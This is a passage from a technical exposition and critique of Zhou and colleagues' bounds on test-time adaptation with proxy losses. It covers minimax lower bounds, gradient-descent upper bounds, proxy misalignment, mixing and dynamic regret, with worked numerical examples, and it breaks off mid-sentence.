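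The algorithm can tell which world it is in only from the gradients. The expected gradients in the two worlds differ by the same amount at every θ, αD ≈ 0.283, so the algorithm cannot learn faster by choosing θ cleverly. The noise in a batch gradient has a standard deviation of 3/√16 = 0.75, more than twice this difference, so a single batch provides little evidence about which world it came from.

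The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much more likely the data are under the true world than under the other one, on average and on a logarithmic scale. For two bell curves with the same variance v, it is the squared difference of their means divided by 2v. Here that is 0.08/(2 × 0.5625) = 0.071 per batch. The divergences of independent batches add up, so τ batches give 0.071τ.

We still need to find how much divergence a reliable guess requires. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give any one event. Krishnamurthy's notes prove that the best possible guess between two equally likely worlds is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV). An error probability of at most 0.1 therefore requires a TV of at least 0.8. By Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ KL/2, so the divergence must be at least 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. Dividing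 1.28 by 0.071 gives 18.0 steps.

When ζ is positive, the proof adds a constant b to the proxy gradient, as in the one-parameter example. The proxy's optimum θ\* then lies b/α away from θ₀. Moving from θ\* towards θ₀ lowers the task loss at first, so θ can be further from θ\* on that side before the excess risk reaches ε. The alignment condition limits b/α to at most √(ζ/α). To allow for the largest such bias, Zhou and colleagues set

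D = 2(√(ζ/α + 2ε) + √(ζ/α))

The remaining steps are the same and lead to the general formula.

### What the bound depends on

For ζ = 0 the formula simplifies to

τ ≥ σ²C_φ(1 − 2δ)² / (2Bα²ε)

Doubling the batch size halves the number of steps required, but the number of inputs stays the same (288 in the example), so the theorem is essentially a lower bound on the amount of data.

Halving ε doubles the number of steps needed. The distance between the two worlds can then shrink by a factor of √2, and the information in each gradient is proportional to the square of that distance, so each gradient carries half as much.

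Halving α quadruples the number of steps, from 18 to 72. Only the ratio σ/α matters, so multiplying the proxy by a constant again leaves the number unchanged. But in the two worlds, α is also the curvature of the proxy loss, so a weakly aligned proxy is also flat. The theorem requires this curvature to be at least μ, so the construction works only for α ≥ μ. If α falls below a fixed μ, this proof no longer shows that the number of steps grows as 1/α².

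The dependence on δ is weaker than it should be, because Pinsker's inequality is loose when the two worlds are easy to tell apart. For bell curves one can calculate the total variation distance exactly. The same two worlds then require these numbers of steps:

| δ | Bound from Pinsker's inequality | Exact requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 27 | 152 |

An operator who wants high reliability thus needs far more data than the formula suggests.

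The bound also does not depend on how many parameters the algorithm adapts. Krishnamurthy observes that two-point arguments give tight bounds for simple problems, typically in one dimension, but work poorly in higher dimensions. Agarwal and colleagues use many possible worlds instead of two. They show that for convex losses over a cube of parameters, without assuming strong convexity, the minimum number of steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A method that updates thousands of parameters could therefore need many more steps than the two-point bound gives, though the strong convexity assumed for that bound may limit the increase.

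### Dependent inputs

Zhou and colleagues use the mixing coefficient φ(k) to describe how strongly successive inputs depend on one another. It is the most that any knowledge of the stream up to some moment can change the probability of any event at least k places later. They assume that φ(k) ≤ ϱᵏ for some ϱ below 1.

The variance of a batch gradient is the sum of the B individual variances and of the covariances between all pairs, divided by B². The individual variances contribute at most Bσ². For two inputs k places apart, a standard inequality limits the correlation to 2√φ(k), so the covariance of their gradients is at most 2σ²ϱ^(k/2). There are fewer than B pairs at each distance k, and each covariance counts twice. The variance is therefore at most

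(1/B²) × (Bσ² + 4Bσ² Σₖ ϱ^(k/2)) = (σ²/B) × (1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ))

The last factor, C_φ, equals 1 + 4 × 0.5/0.5 = 5 at ϱ = 0.25. A batch of 64 inputs is then equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and the bound in the example rises from 18 steps to 90.

C_φ is a cautious estimate. *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions* (Bradley, 2005) gives a tighter inequality that also uses the mixing coefficient of the stream run backwards. If that coefficient decays at the same rate, the correlation is at most 2ϱᵏ and the factor becomes 1 + 4ϱ/(1 − ϱ). At ϱ = 0.25 this is 2.3 instead of 5, so 64 inputs count as about 27 independent ones. When dependence is strong, the original formula gives a factor that is far too large. At ϱ = 0.81, C_φ is 37, so a batch of 16 would count as less than half an independent input, even though averaging can't make the gradient noisier than that of the noisiest single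 input.

The factor C_φ in the lower bound is less well supported than the rest of the formula, because Zhou and colleagues set the oracle's noise to the maximum without constructing a stream that produces it. An upper bound can safely overestimate the noise, but a lower bound needs a case in which the noise is actually that large.

Dependence between data points can make learning harder. *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (Bresler, 2020) studies a related problem, linear regression on labelled data in which each point depends on the one before. Its lower bounds grow with the mixing time, which is roughly how far apart two points must be to be nearly independent. In general, no algorithm does substantially better than one that keeps a single point from each stretch of about that length and discards the rest. For one kind of sequence, however, a method that stores and reuses past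 data achieves a much lower error.

### Does misalignment create an error floor?

Zhou and colleagues interpret the ζ terms in the bound as a sign of an error floor, because these terms do not vanish as ε goes to zero. But they are in the denominator, where they make the bound smaller. With the same settings as before and independent inputs, the formula gives these minimum numbers of steps:

| ε | ζ = 0 | ζ = 0.001 | ζ = 0.1 |
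|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 15.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 180 | 116 | 8.2 |
| 0.01 | 1,800 | 482 | 8.9 |
| approaching 0 | no limit | 900 | 9.0 |

The bound stays finite for every positive ζ and grows without limit only for the perfectly aligned proxy. If there were an error floor, the bound would have to be infinite for any ε below it, because no number of steps would be enough.

The lower figures at larger ζ also don't mean that misalignment speeds up recovery. Any proxy that satisfies the alignment condition with ζ = 0 also satisfies it with ζ = 0.1, so the class of problems with ζ = 0.1 includes the two worlds that require 18 steps. The minimum of 18 therefore applies across the first row, and each other row's figure for ζ = 0 applies across that row. The formula falls only because the proof moves the worlds further apart as ζ grows, which makes them easier to distinguish. At ζ = 0.1 and ε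 = 1, the proof allows a bias b of up to 0.1 but uses only about 0.009.

Gradient descent has no floor in its excess risk when the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t. *Making Gradient Descent Optimal for Strongly Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan, 2011) gives a standard bound for this case. If the expected squared length of the gradients is at most G², the expected squared distance from the minimum after T steps is at most 4G²/(μ²T). The theorem on adaptation assumes that the proxy is strongly convex, so this bound applies to the proxy as long as each batch gives an unbiased gradient. The parameters then approach θ\* as closely as desired, the task loss approaches R, and ζ does not affect the guarantee. Plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate also comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound when ζ is small enough.

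Misalignment does create an unavoidable gap between R and the lowest achievable task loss. Suppose that θ₀ is 0 in one world and 2 in another, and that the expected proxy gradient is 0.2(θ − 1) in both. Each world satisfies the alignment condition with α = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1. If the gradient noise is also the same, an algorithm cannot tell the two worlds apart, however many gradients it samples. At θ = 1 the task loss is 0.5 above its minimum in both worlds, and any other choice is worse in one of them. This gap equals the limit ζ/(2αμ) on R − ℓ_min from the previous section, with μ = 1 for the task loss. The excess risk at θ = 1 is still zero because it is measured relative to R.

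Hu, Prashanth and colleagues (2016) reach the same conclusion for a broader class in *(Bandit) Convex Optimization with Biased Noisy Gradient Oracles*. They measure error against the true optimum and note that their proof extends to gradients with a constant bias. With such a bias, every algorithm's worst-case error stays above a fixed positive amount, however many gradients it receives.

### Why the shift must be large enough

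With ε = 1 and ζ = 0, the theorem requires s, the distance between the two worlds' optima, to be at least 2.83. If the optima were closer together, the starting point halfway between them would be within 1.41 of both. An algorithm that never updated the model would then meet the target, so the two worlds would give no lower bound on the number of steps.

We can picture the old data as midway between the two worlds. The shift then moves the best parameter by 1.41 in either direction, just enough to raise the old model's excess risk from zero to 1. A smaller shift would leave the old model acceptable.

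Beyond this threshold, the lower bound does not depend on the size of the shift. The proof covers only the data needed to determine which direction to move, and two worlds that were farther apart would be easier to distinguish. An algorithm that takes small steps also needs time to cover the distance, but that time is due to the algorithm's step size, not the information in the data.

### Algorithms that see the inputs

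Real adaptation methods receive the inputs themselves, which the oracle model does not provide. How much this helps depends on the data. In the proof's two worlds, each input is x = θ₀ + U, where U is noise with a standard deviation of σ/α = 30, and the proxy gradient for that input is α(θ − x) + b. If U is normally distributed, the average of the inputs contains all their information about θ₀. An algorithm that uses the proxy's formula can compute this average from the batch gradient, so access to the individual inputs gives it no advantage.

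Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues' lower bounds for ordinary convex optimisation still hold if the oracle returns a whole noisy loss function instead of its gradient at one point. An algorithm has that kind of information when it stores a batch and computes gradients on it at many values of θ.

Suppose instead that the noise U is either +30 or −30, with equal probability. The inputs in world A are then −30 or 30, and those in world B are about −27.2 or 32.8, so an algorithm that knows the two possibilities can identify the world from a single input. Zhou and colleagues allow any bounded noise with this variance when they construct the inputs, but they calculate the information as if the gradient noise followed a bell curve with its extreme tails cut off. For algorithms that see raw inputs, their lower bound therefore holds only if the noise is suitable. A vision system, for example, might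 recognise fog from a handful of images and load parameters that its developers had prepared for fog. The theorem sets no minimum for such a system, because the system does not rely on proxy gradients to find out what has changed.

Methods that see the inputs can also reuse them, whereas every step in the oracle model draws a new batch. *Tent* makes a hundred passes over the handwritten digits, which gives roughly 7,900 updates but only 79 distinct batches. The lower bound should therefore be compared with the number of distinct batches.

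## The upper bound: what plain gradient descent achieves, and what misalignment costs

The lower bound gives a number of steps that every algorithm needs on some problem, but it does not show that any algorithm manages with so few. Zhou and colleagues therefore analyse a very simple one, which predicts on each batch and then takes one step down the proxy gradient with a fixed learning rate η. They prove that, with a suitable η, it recovers from a shift of size s within

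τ ≤ constant × C_φ/(Bα²ε) × log((s + ε)/ε)

steps. Apart from the logarithm, this has the same form as the lower bound for a perfectly aligned proxy.

The theorem keeps the earlier assumptions about the losses and the data stream and adds three conditions. The model's excess risk before the shift was at most ε. The alignment bias is small enough that ζ/(αμ) ≤ εδ/2. The gradients are noisy enough that BG² ≤ σ²C_φ, where G is an upper bound on their norm.

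### How the excess risk shrinks

The proof starts from the smoothness inequality for one step and averages it over the noise in the batch. The alignment condition makes the inner product of the two gradients at least α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ, and the expected squared length of the batch gradient is at most G² + σ²C_φ/B. One step therefore changes the expected task loss by at most

−ηα‖∇ℓ‖² + ηζ + ½Lη²(G² + σ²C_φ/B)

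Because R is never below ℓ_min, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition implies that ‖∇ℓ‖² is at least 2μ(ℓ − R), which brings in the excess risk. If E_t is the expected excess risk after t steps, then

E_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 2ηαμ)E_t + ηζ + ½Lη²(G² + σ²C_φ/B)

Each step removes a fixed fraction of the excess risk and adds a fixed amount. Repeating this t times gives

E_t ≤ (1 − 2ηαμ)ᵗE₀ + ζ/(2αμ) + (Lη/(4αμ))(G² + σ²C_φ/B)

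The three terms come from too few steps, misalignment and noise, as in the earlier bound for biased gradients. Only the noise term shrinks as η decreases.

The starting error E₀ has three parts. The old parameters had an excess risk of up to ε before the shift, the shift changes their task loss, and it also changes R, because the proxy's optimum moves. The proxy's strong convexity limits the change in R, since the minimum of a sharply curved function cannot move far when its gradient changes a little. The proof uses strong convexity only for this step. The three parts add up to at most ε plus a constant times s.

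### From an average to a probability

Recovery requires the excess risk to exceed ε with probability at most δ, but the inequality above only limits its average. Zhou and colleagues use Markov's inequality to turn the limit on the average into a limit on the probability. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average A exceeds ε with probability at most A/ε. For this bound to be at most δ, the average must fall to about εδ. Excess risk can be negative, but never below −ζ/(2αμ), so the proof first adds ζ/(2αμ) to make it nonnegative.

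This leaves a budget of εδ to divide up. The correction for negative values takes a quarter, the misalignment term another quarter, and the two parts of the noise term an eighth each. The last quarter is for what remains of the starting error. The share for noise determines the learning rate,

η = Bαμεδ/(2Lσ²C_φ)

and the share for the starting error determines the number of steps,

t = (1/(2ηαμ)) × log(4E₀/(εδ)) = (Lσ²C_φ/(Bα²μ²εδ)) × log(4E₀/(εδ))

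The bound stays below its target from then on, as the definition of recovery requires. The square of α appears because weak alignment slows recovery in two ways. A step of a given size makes less progress, and the steps must be smaller to keep the noise in proportion to that progress.

The theorem guarantees that a good learning rate η exists, but an operator can't compute it because α depends on labels.

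### How closely the bounds match

In the earlier example with σ = 3, B = 16, α = 0.1, ε = 1, δ = 0.1, independent inputs and no alignment bias, a model that starts 3 away from θ₀ has an excess risk of 4.5. The task loss ½(θ − θ₀)² has L = μ = 1. With these values, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.009 and guarantees recovery within about 2,900 steps. The exact minimum for the two worlds in the previous section was 46 steps.

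Most of this difference comes from the proof. If the noise is normally distributed, one can calculate how the method behaves in the example, and with a learning rate of 0.2 it recovers after 97 steps. A learning rate that shrinks as 1/(αt) does better still. The parameter after t steps is then the average of t independent estimates of θ\*, each with a standard deviation of 0.75/0.1 = 7.5, and the starting point no longer matters. Calculated in this way, the numbers of steps are:

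| δ | Minimum for any algorithm | Descent with learning rate 1/(αt) | Guarantee from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 77 | 2,900 |
| 0.01 | 152 | 187 | 42,000 |

The last column grows quickly because Markov's inequality puts a factor of 1/δ into the bound. Zhou and colleagues treat δ as a constant in the theorem and show this factor only in the proof. A better argument replaces this factor with roughly log(1/δ). Rakhlin and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex loss with bounded gradients, the squared distance from the minimum after T steps is at most proportional to log(log(T)/δ)/T, with probability at least 1 − δ. Their constant is 624, so the improvement helps only when δ is very small.

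The logarithm of the shift size is avoidable too. It comes from the fixed learning rate, which has to be small enough for the final accuracy from the first step onwards. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, study ordinary stochastic gradient descent, where the gradients are right on average. With a learning rate that falls roughly as 1/t, the error also falls as 1/t, without a logarithm. Applying their argument to the inequality for E_{t+1} gives

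E_t ≤ ζ/(2αμ) + (L/(2α²μ²t))(G² + σ²C_φ/B)

The starting error disappears because the first step in the schedule is large enough to cancel it, but the misalignment term remains. A shrinking learning rate suits a single shift but would leave the model slow to respond to the next shift.

Zhou and colleagues define G as a limit on the gradient for every single input, which makes the noise condition BG² ≤ σ²C_φ restrictive. The variance of a gradient cannot exceed its largest squared length, so if σ² is the actual variance, then G² ≥ σ² and the condition requires C_φ ≥ B. A batch would then count as at most one independent input. But in the step that needs this condition, the proof uses G only to limit the average proxy gradient. If G limits only that average, the condition requires the noise in a batch gradient to be at least as large as the average gradient. This holds in the example, where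 the noise is 0.75 and the average gradient is at most 0.3.

When batches are too large for the condition, G² replaces σ²C_φ/B as the main term in the proof, and larger batches no longer reduce the guaranteed number of steps. In the proof, this effect does not depend on B but still grows as 1/(α²εδ), although Zhou and colleagues describe it as an additive constant.

The theorem also assumes that each batch gradient is unbiased given everything that came before it, which is doubtful when inputs depend on one another. In a video stream, for example, the next batch resembles the last one, to which the model has just adapted, so its gradient is biased. The factor C_φ accounts for dependence within a batch but not between batches.

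The theorem also holds the constants L and μ fixed, but they can matter more than any quantity shown in its bound. Karimi and colleagues give x² + 3 sin² x as a non-convex loss that satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with μ = 1/32. Its curvature reaches 8, so the factor L/μ² in the number of steps is 8,192, compared with 1 for the parabola in the example. They also note that typical deep networks have points where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum, which is incompatible with the condition. Zhou and colleagues therefore assume the condition only near the starting model.

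They conclude from their two bounds that no algorithm can do much better without better feedback or more structure. For a well-aligned proxy, this is right about the dependence on the batch size B and the target accuracy ε, because no algorithm can improve on 1/(Bε) by more than a constant factor. The dependence on α is less settled.

### The condition on alignment bias

The theorem requires ζ/(αμ) ≤ εδ/2. Zhou and colleagues call this a minimal feasibility condition and say that if it fails, no algorithm can guarantee recovery, however long it runs.

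The one-parameter example with a biased proxy contradicts this. Its proxy gradient is 0.2(θ − θ₀) + 0.1, which satisfies the alignment condition with α = 0.1 and ζ = 0.025, and its task loss has μ = 1. So ζ/(αμ) is 0.25, and with δ = 0.1 the theorem covers only targets ε ≥ 5. A model that starts at θ₀ + 2 has an excess risk of 1.875, so it meets such a target before adapting. Yet without noise, proxy descent brings the model's excess risk below 0.1 in four steps and keeps it there.

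The condition comes from how the proof measures progress. The proof allows for damage of ηζ at every step, which accumulates to ζ/(2αμ) whatever the learning rate. Such a floor is genuine when loss is measured from the lowest achievable task loss, ℓ_min. Demidovich and colleagues measure from there and prove a similar bound for biased gradient descent, with a floor of ζ/(αμ) in the present notation. Zhou and colleagues instead measure from R, which already includes the damage from misalignment. Replacing ℓ_min with R in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz step is valid, but it counts that damage twice. In the one-parameter example, ζ/(2αμ) is 0.125, which equals the gap between R and ℓ_min, so the same inequality measured from ℓ_min would leave no floor above R.

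The condition is still useful for checking whether R is a good target. Since R − ℓ_min is at most ζ/(2αμ), the condition keeps this gap below εδ/4. A model that recovers to within ε of R is then within about ε of the best possible task loss. If the condition fails, the model can still recover to near R, but R may be well above the best possible task loss.

### Convergence to the proxy's own minimum

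The following calculation uses the assumptions in Zhou and colleagues' paper but does not appear there. It tracks the distance between θ and θ\* instead of the task loss.

Run proxy descent with learning rate 1/(μt), where μ is the constant of the proxy's strong convexity, and whenever a step would leave the neighbourhood, move the parameter back to the nearest point inside it. Under the noise condition, the expected squared length of a batch gradient is at most 2σ²C_φ/B. The standard bound from Rakhlin and colleagues then gives

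E‖θ_t − θ\*‖² ≤ 8σ²C_φ/(Bμ²t)

This step needs strong convexity and batch gradients that are unbiased given the past, but not the alignment condition.

Next, the distance has to be turned into excess risk. Smoothness of the task loss gives

ℓ(θ) − R ≤ ‖∇ℓ(θ\*)‖ × ‖θ − θ\*‖ + ½L‖θ − θ\*‖²

Alignment enters here, and only at the single point θ\*, where it limits ‖∇ℓ(θ\*)‖ to √(ζ/α). The excess risk is then at most ε if each term on the right is at most ε/2, which holds when

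‖θ − θ\*‖² ≤ min(αε²/(4ζ), ε/L)

Finally, Markov's inequality, applied to the squared distance, shows that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ once

t ≥ (8σ²C_φ/(Bμ²δ)) × max(4ζ/(αε²), L/ε)

This number is finite for every positive ε and any ζ. The excess risk over R therefore falls below any positive target, and the condition ζ/(αμ) ≤ εδ/2 is not needed to get there, although one proof requires it. A small fixed learning rate would also work, but it would add a logarithmic factor to the number of steps. The shrinking rate requires a value for μ, which can be estimated without labels when μ is the proxy's curvature. Underestimating μ only makes adaptation slower, but if the estimate is much too high, the steps become too small and the guarantee can fail.

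When ζ = 0, the required number of steps is of order Lσ²C_φ/(Bμ²ε), which does not contain α. So if α falls while the proxy's curvature stays fixed, the number of steps does not grow as 1/α² indefinitely. This is consistent with the lower bound, whose construction requires α ≥ μ. Weak alignment therefore produces the 1/α² growth when the proxy is also flat.

Everything in this section assumes that the proxy is strongly convex, which is a demanding assumption for a proxy such as entropy. If the proxy satisfied only the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, it could have many minima, as Karimi and colleagues point out, and these could have different task losses. R would then depend on which minimum the algorithm reached. Without any condition on curvature, the proxy may have no minimum, as in Ajalloeian and Stich's counterexample, where the parameter drifts away without limit.

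### Why misalignment slows the approach to R

The maximum in the step count switches from L/ε to 4ζ/(αε²) when ε falls below 4ζ/(αL). Below that threshold, halving ε quadruples the number of steps instead of doubling it.

The reason is the slope of the task loss at θ\*. With a perfectly aligned proxy, θ\* also minimizes the task loss, and a small displacement d raises that loss by only about d². With a biased proxy, the task loss has a nonzero slope at θ\*, and a small uphill displacement raises it in proportion to d. Gradient noise displaces the parameter in both directions, so it has to be much smaller with a biased proxy to reach the same excess risk.

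In the one-parameter example, the step counts can again be calculated exactly for normally distributed noise. With σ = 3, B = 16, δ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1/(0.2t), proxy descent needs this many steps:

| ε | Proxy gradient 0.2(θ − θ₀) | Proxy gradient 0.2(θ − θ₀) + 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 191 | 792 |
| 0.01 | 1,903 | about 60,000 |

The general formula gives much higher step counts (112,500 instead of 792 for the biased proxy at ε = 0.1), mainly because of Markov's inequality and the standard bound's loose constant. But it predicts the change in rate correctly.

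A cleverer algorithm could not avoid this slowdown, as a variation on the two-world argument shows. Suppose the best parameter is θ_A in world A and a larger value, θ_B, in world B. The bias puts the proxy's optimum 0.5 above θ_A in world A and 0.5 below θ_B in world B. For ε = 0.1, a parameter counts as recovered if it is within 0.671 of the best one, so if θ_A and θ_B are slightly more than 1.342 apart, no parameter counts as recovered in both worlds. But the two proxy optima are only 0.342 apart, and the expected gradients differ by just 0.068, less than a tenth of the noise in a batch. Telling the worlds apart with an error probability of 0.1 therefore takes about 790 batches, almost the same number as proxy descent needs.

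For independent inputs and a proxy whose curvature is 2α, the same calculation gives

τ ≥ σ²(1 − 2δ)² / [4Bα²(√(ζ/α + 2ε) − √(ζ/α))²]

Apart from the factor of 4, this is Zhou and colleagues' lower bound with a minus sign in place of the plus. The bias points the same way in both of their worlds, so the gradients stay easy to distinguish and their bound stays finite as ε goes to zero. With opposite biases, the bound grows as ζ/(α³ε²), which matches the upper bound's rate when the proxy's curvature is comparable to α.

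The extra steps do little to lower task loss. In the example, going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 takes about 59,000 more batches, or nearly a million inputs, and lowers the guaranteed task loss from 0.225 above its minimum to 0.135 above it. The gap between R and ℓ_min makes up 0.125 of that 0.135, and further proxy steps cannot remove it. The slow rate begins at a target accuracy of order ζ/(αL), while the gap can be as large as ζ/(2αμ), and μ ≤ L. So by the time misalignment noticeably slows an algorithm, the remaining excess risk may be no larger than the gap.

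## Guarantees over a stream that keeps changing

The bounds so far concern one shift followed by a stable distribution. The input from a camera on a moving car keeps shifting as the light fades, rain starts and the road surface changes. Zhou and colleagues approximate such a stream by a sequence of stable segments, assume that the model recovers within each segment, and count the steps it spends recovering.

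### Cutting the stream into segments

To measure how far the data have moved, the paper again uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average move that turns one distribution, P, into another, Q:

W₁(P, Q) = min over plans of E‖z − z′‖

where a plan pairs off the points z of P with the points z′ of Q. Sliding a whole distribution 0.3 to the right gives a distance of 0.3, and so does moving a tenth of it 3 to the right. As Pun, Farokhi and Shames (2023), in *Distributionally Time-Varying Online Stochastic Optimization under Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, point out, this distance works even when the two distributions cover different values, unlike the KL divergence. It also translates easily into losses. If moving an example by one unit changes its loss by at most L_x, the average losses under P and Q differ by at most L_x × W₁(P, Q).

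Write V for the total drift, the sum of the distances between each step's distribution and the next. Given a resolution Δ, a greedy procedure cuts the stream as follows:

1. Take the first distribution as the anchor.
2. As long as the current distribution is within Δ/2 of the anchor, treat it as equal to the anchor.
3. When it is further away, declare a shift and make the current distribution the new anchor.

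The procedure is used only in the proof, because it requires the true distributions, including the labels. Each declared shift accounts for more than Δ/2 of the total drift V, so there are K < 2V/Δ shifts and K + 1 segments. A stream with V = 10 and Δ = 1 has at most 19 shifts and 20 segments. Zhou and colleagues also assume that no single step moves the distribution by more than Δ/2, which keeps successive anchors within Δ of each other.

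### The share of steps above the target

The reliability theorem bounds the expected share of steps at which the excess risk is above ε. If the model recovers within τ steps on every segment, that share is at most

δ + (K + 1)τ/T

for a stream of T steps. The proof counts every step in a recovery period as a failure and gives every other step a failure probability of δ. With T = 10,000, K = 19, τ = 80 and δ = 0.1, the 20 recovery periods take up 1,600 steps, or 16% of the stream, and the bound is 26%. (Only the remaining 84% of steps carry the 10% risk, so a slightly more careful count gives 24.4%.) With 113 segments or more, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

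The τ in this formula is not the recovery time for ε itself. Treating a drifting distribution as constant introduces an error of up to ΛΔ, so the model must recover to the stricter target ε′ = ε − ΛΔ on each segment. The constant is

Λ = L_x + G·L_∇ψ/μ

L_∇ψ bounds how much the proxy gradient changes per unit change in the input, G bounds the gradient norm, and μ is the proxy's strong convexity constant. The L_x term accounts for the change in a fixed model's loss. The other term accounts for the movement of the proxy optimum, which shifts by at most L_∇ψ/μ per unit of drift and changes the task loss by at most G per unit it shifts.

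A coarser resolution Δ gives fewer segments but a stricter ε′. Suppose the proxy is perfectly aligned and τ = c/ε′ for some constant c. The recovery share is then roughly 2Vc/(Δ(ε − ΛΔ)T), which is smallest at Δ = ε/(2Λ), where it equals 8ΛcV/(ε²T). Halving ε therefore quadruples the bound on the share of steps spent in recovery, whereas after a single shift it doubles the recovery time.

### Recovery within a segment is an assumption

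The single-shift upper bound does not supply the recovery time that the theorem needs, because it requires a stationary distribution and the real data keep moving within every segment. This movement can bias the proxy gradient by up to L_∇ψΔ/2 relative to the anchor's expected gradient. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that they assume recovery on the original stream rather than derive it.

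The single-shift bound also assumes that the model had recovered before the shift. On a long stream, this assumption can fail, either by chance or because the previous segment was shorter than τ. Errors can then carry over from one segment to the next. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes accumulated errors as a cause of collapse.

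### The theorem covers only small shifts

The requirement ε > ΛΔ means that no single change of segment can push a fully adapted model above the target. If a model is at the proxy optimum of one segment when the next begins, the optimum moves by at most L_∇ψΔ/μ. The model's excess risk is then at most G·L_∇ψΔ/μ, which is no more than ΛΔ and therefore below ε. For a sudden change in the original stream, the limit is half as large, because one step may cover only Δ/2. The theorem therefore excludes sudden shifts that immediately make a fully adapted model unacceptable, as when a car drives into fog too thick for its vision system. In the streams the theorem covers, adaptation matters because small changes add up.

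The minimax lower bound concerns the opposite situation, in which the shift is large enough to make adaptation necessary. For a perfectly aligned proxy it requires Δ ≥ 2√(2ε). Combining this with ε > ΛΔ gives

ε > 2Λ√(2ε), and so ε > 8Λ²

With Λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the lower bound requires Δ to be at least 0.89, while the reliability theorem requires it to be below 0.1, so no Δ satisfies both. A larger ε does not help in the two worlds behind the lower bound. Their optima are 2√(2ε) apart, so gradients in the neighbourhood reach at least that length. Since L_∇ψ/μ is 1, Λ is also at least 2√(2ε), and ΛΔ is at least 8ε.

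This comparison uses the same ε in both theorems, although the reliability theorem uses the recovery time for ε′. At ε′ the lower bound requires only Δ ≥ 2√(2ε′). A suitable Δ exists for every ε, but it has to be so coarse that it uses up nearly all of the tolerance. With Λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, Δ must lie between 0.0988 and 0.1, so ε′ is at most 0.0012, and the model would have to recover to a target about 80 times stricter than the one its operator wants. In general, when ε is small compared with Λ², ε′ can be at most about ε²/(8Λ²).

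For small target errors, the two theorems together do not prove that some share of steps must be bad. At ordinary resolutions, the lower bound does not apply to the changes between segments, and the reliability theorem is only an upper bound.

Most of these restrictions do not apply to streams that are constant between sudden shifts. The anchors then describe the data exactly, so the error ΛΔ disappears, and the same counting argument works for shifts of any size with the recovery time for ε. The recovery time can also be derived if the operator knows when the shifts occur. Restarting proxy descent at each shift with the learning rate 1/(μt), where t counts the steps since the restart, gives the distance bound from the previous section, which does not depend on where the model starts.

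### Dynamic regret

Research on online learning, in which a model makes decisions and updates itself as data arrive, usually measures performance on a changing stream by dynamic regret. This is the sum over all steps of the model's expected loss minus the loss of a target that moves with the data. The usual target is the lowest loss achievable at each step. Zhou and colleagues use the competitive risk R_t, the task loss at the current proxy optimum:

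Reg(T) = Σₜ E[ℓₜ(θₜ) − Rₜ]

If the excess risk never exceeds M, and ρ is the expected share of steps above ε, then

Reg(T) ≤ T(ε + Mρ)

because every step costs at most ε, or at most M if it is one of the bad ones. In the example with ρ = 0.26, taking ε = 1 and M = 5 gives at most 2.3 per step, or 23,000 in total.

Conversely, a bound on regret limits how often excess risk can be large. If excess risk is never negative, then by Markov's inequality the share of steps where it exceeds ε is at most the average regret divided by ε. So if regret is sublinear (grows more slowly than T), that share goes to zero as T grows, for any fixed ε.

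The reliability theorem cannot give a sublinear regret bound when the size of the shifts stays constant. Δ must be at least twice the largest single-step change, and ε must exceed ΛΔ, so ε cannot shrink as the stream gets longer and the term Tε grows in proportion to T. Zhou and colleagues correctly explain this as a limit of their framework, but in their conclusion they also claim that persistent shifts force linear regret, which an upper bound cannot establish.

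*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) studies convex losses that change over time, with noisy gradients of the true loss. No method can guarantee sublinear regret if the total variation of the losses grows in proportion to the number of steps T, but some method can if it grows more slowly. For strongly convex losses, the best achievable regret is of order √(VT), where V here is the total variation of the losses. Shifts of constant size every 500 steps therefore force linear regret in the worst case, but shifts of the same size that become increasingly rare do not.

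In the one-parameter example, suppose the proxy is perfectly aligned, with α = 0.1, σ = 3 and B = 16, and 19 shifts each move the optimum by 3. Suppose also that the model starts 3 away from its first optimum and that proxy descent restarts at every shift with learning rate 1/(αt). Over 10,000 steps in equal segments, the total expected regret is about 3,900. Spreading the same 19 shifts over a million steps raises the total to about 6,500 but lowers the average per step from 0.39 to 0.0065.

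Regret against R_t leaves out the extra task loss caused by misalignment. In the biased version of the example, the task loss at the proxy optimum is 0.125 above the minimum. A model that stayed at that optimum for 10,000 steps would have zero regret against R_t but a regret of 1,250 against the lowest achievable loss. Regret against the lowest achievable loss would grow linearly with the number of steps even if the data never changed.

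### Tracking a moving optimum directly

Pun and colleagues bound dynamic regret on a drifting stream without dividing it into segments, using Wasserstein distances and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. With constant gradient noise and a suitable learning rate, their bound is sublinear if the total drift and the summed squared changes in the expected gradient both grow more slowly than √T. However, their algorithm uses gradients of the true loss rather than of a proxy.

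Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, give a guarantee for each step. Their result needs a strongly convex loss and unbiased gradients of that loss. The proxy satisfies the first condition by assumption, so if its batch gradients are unbiased the result applies to θ\*ₜ, the proxy optimum at step t. Up to a constant factor,

E‖θₜ − θ\*ₜ‖² ≤ (1 − μη)ᵗ‖θ₀ − θ\*₀‖² + ηv/μ + (d/(μη))²

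where v is the variance of a batch gradient and d is how far the optimum moves per step. The last term is the cost of lagging behind. A smaller learning rate reduces the noise but increases the lag, so no choice of η removes the error.

In the one-parameter example, with the optimum moving steadily by 0.01 per step, the long-run averages can be calculated exactly:

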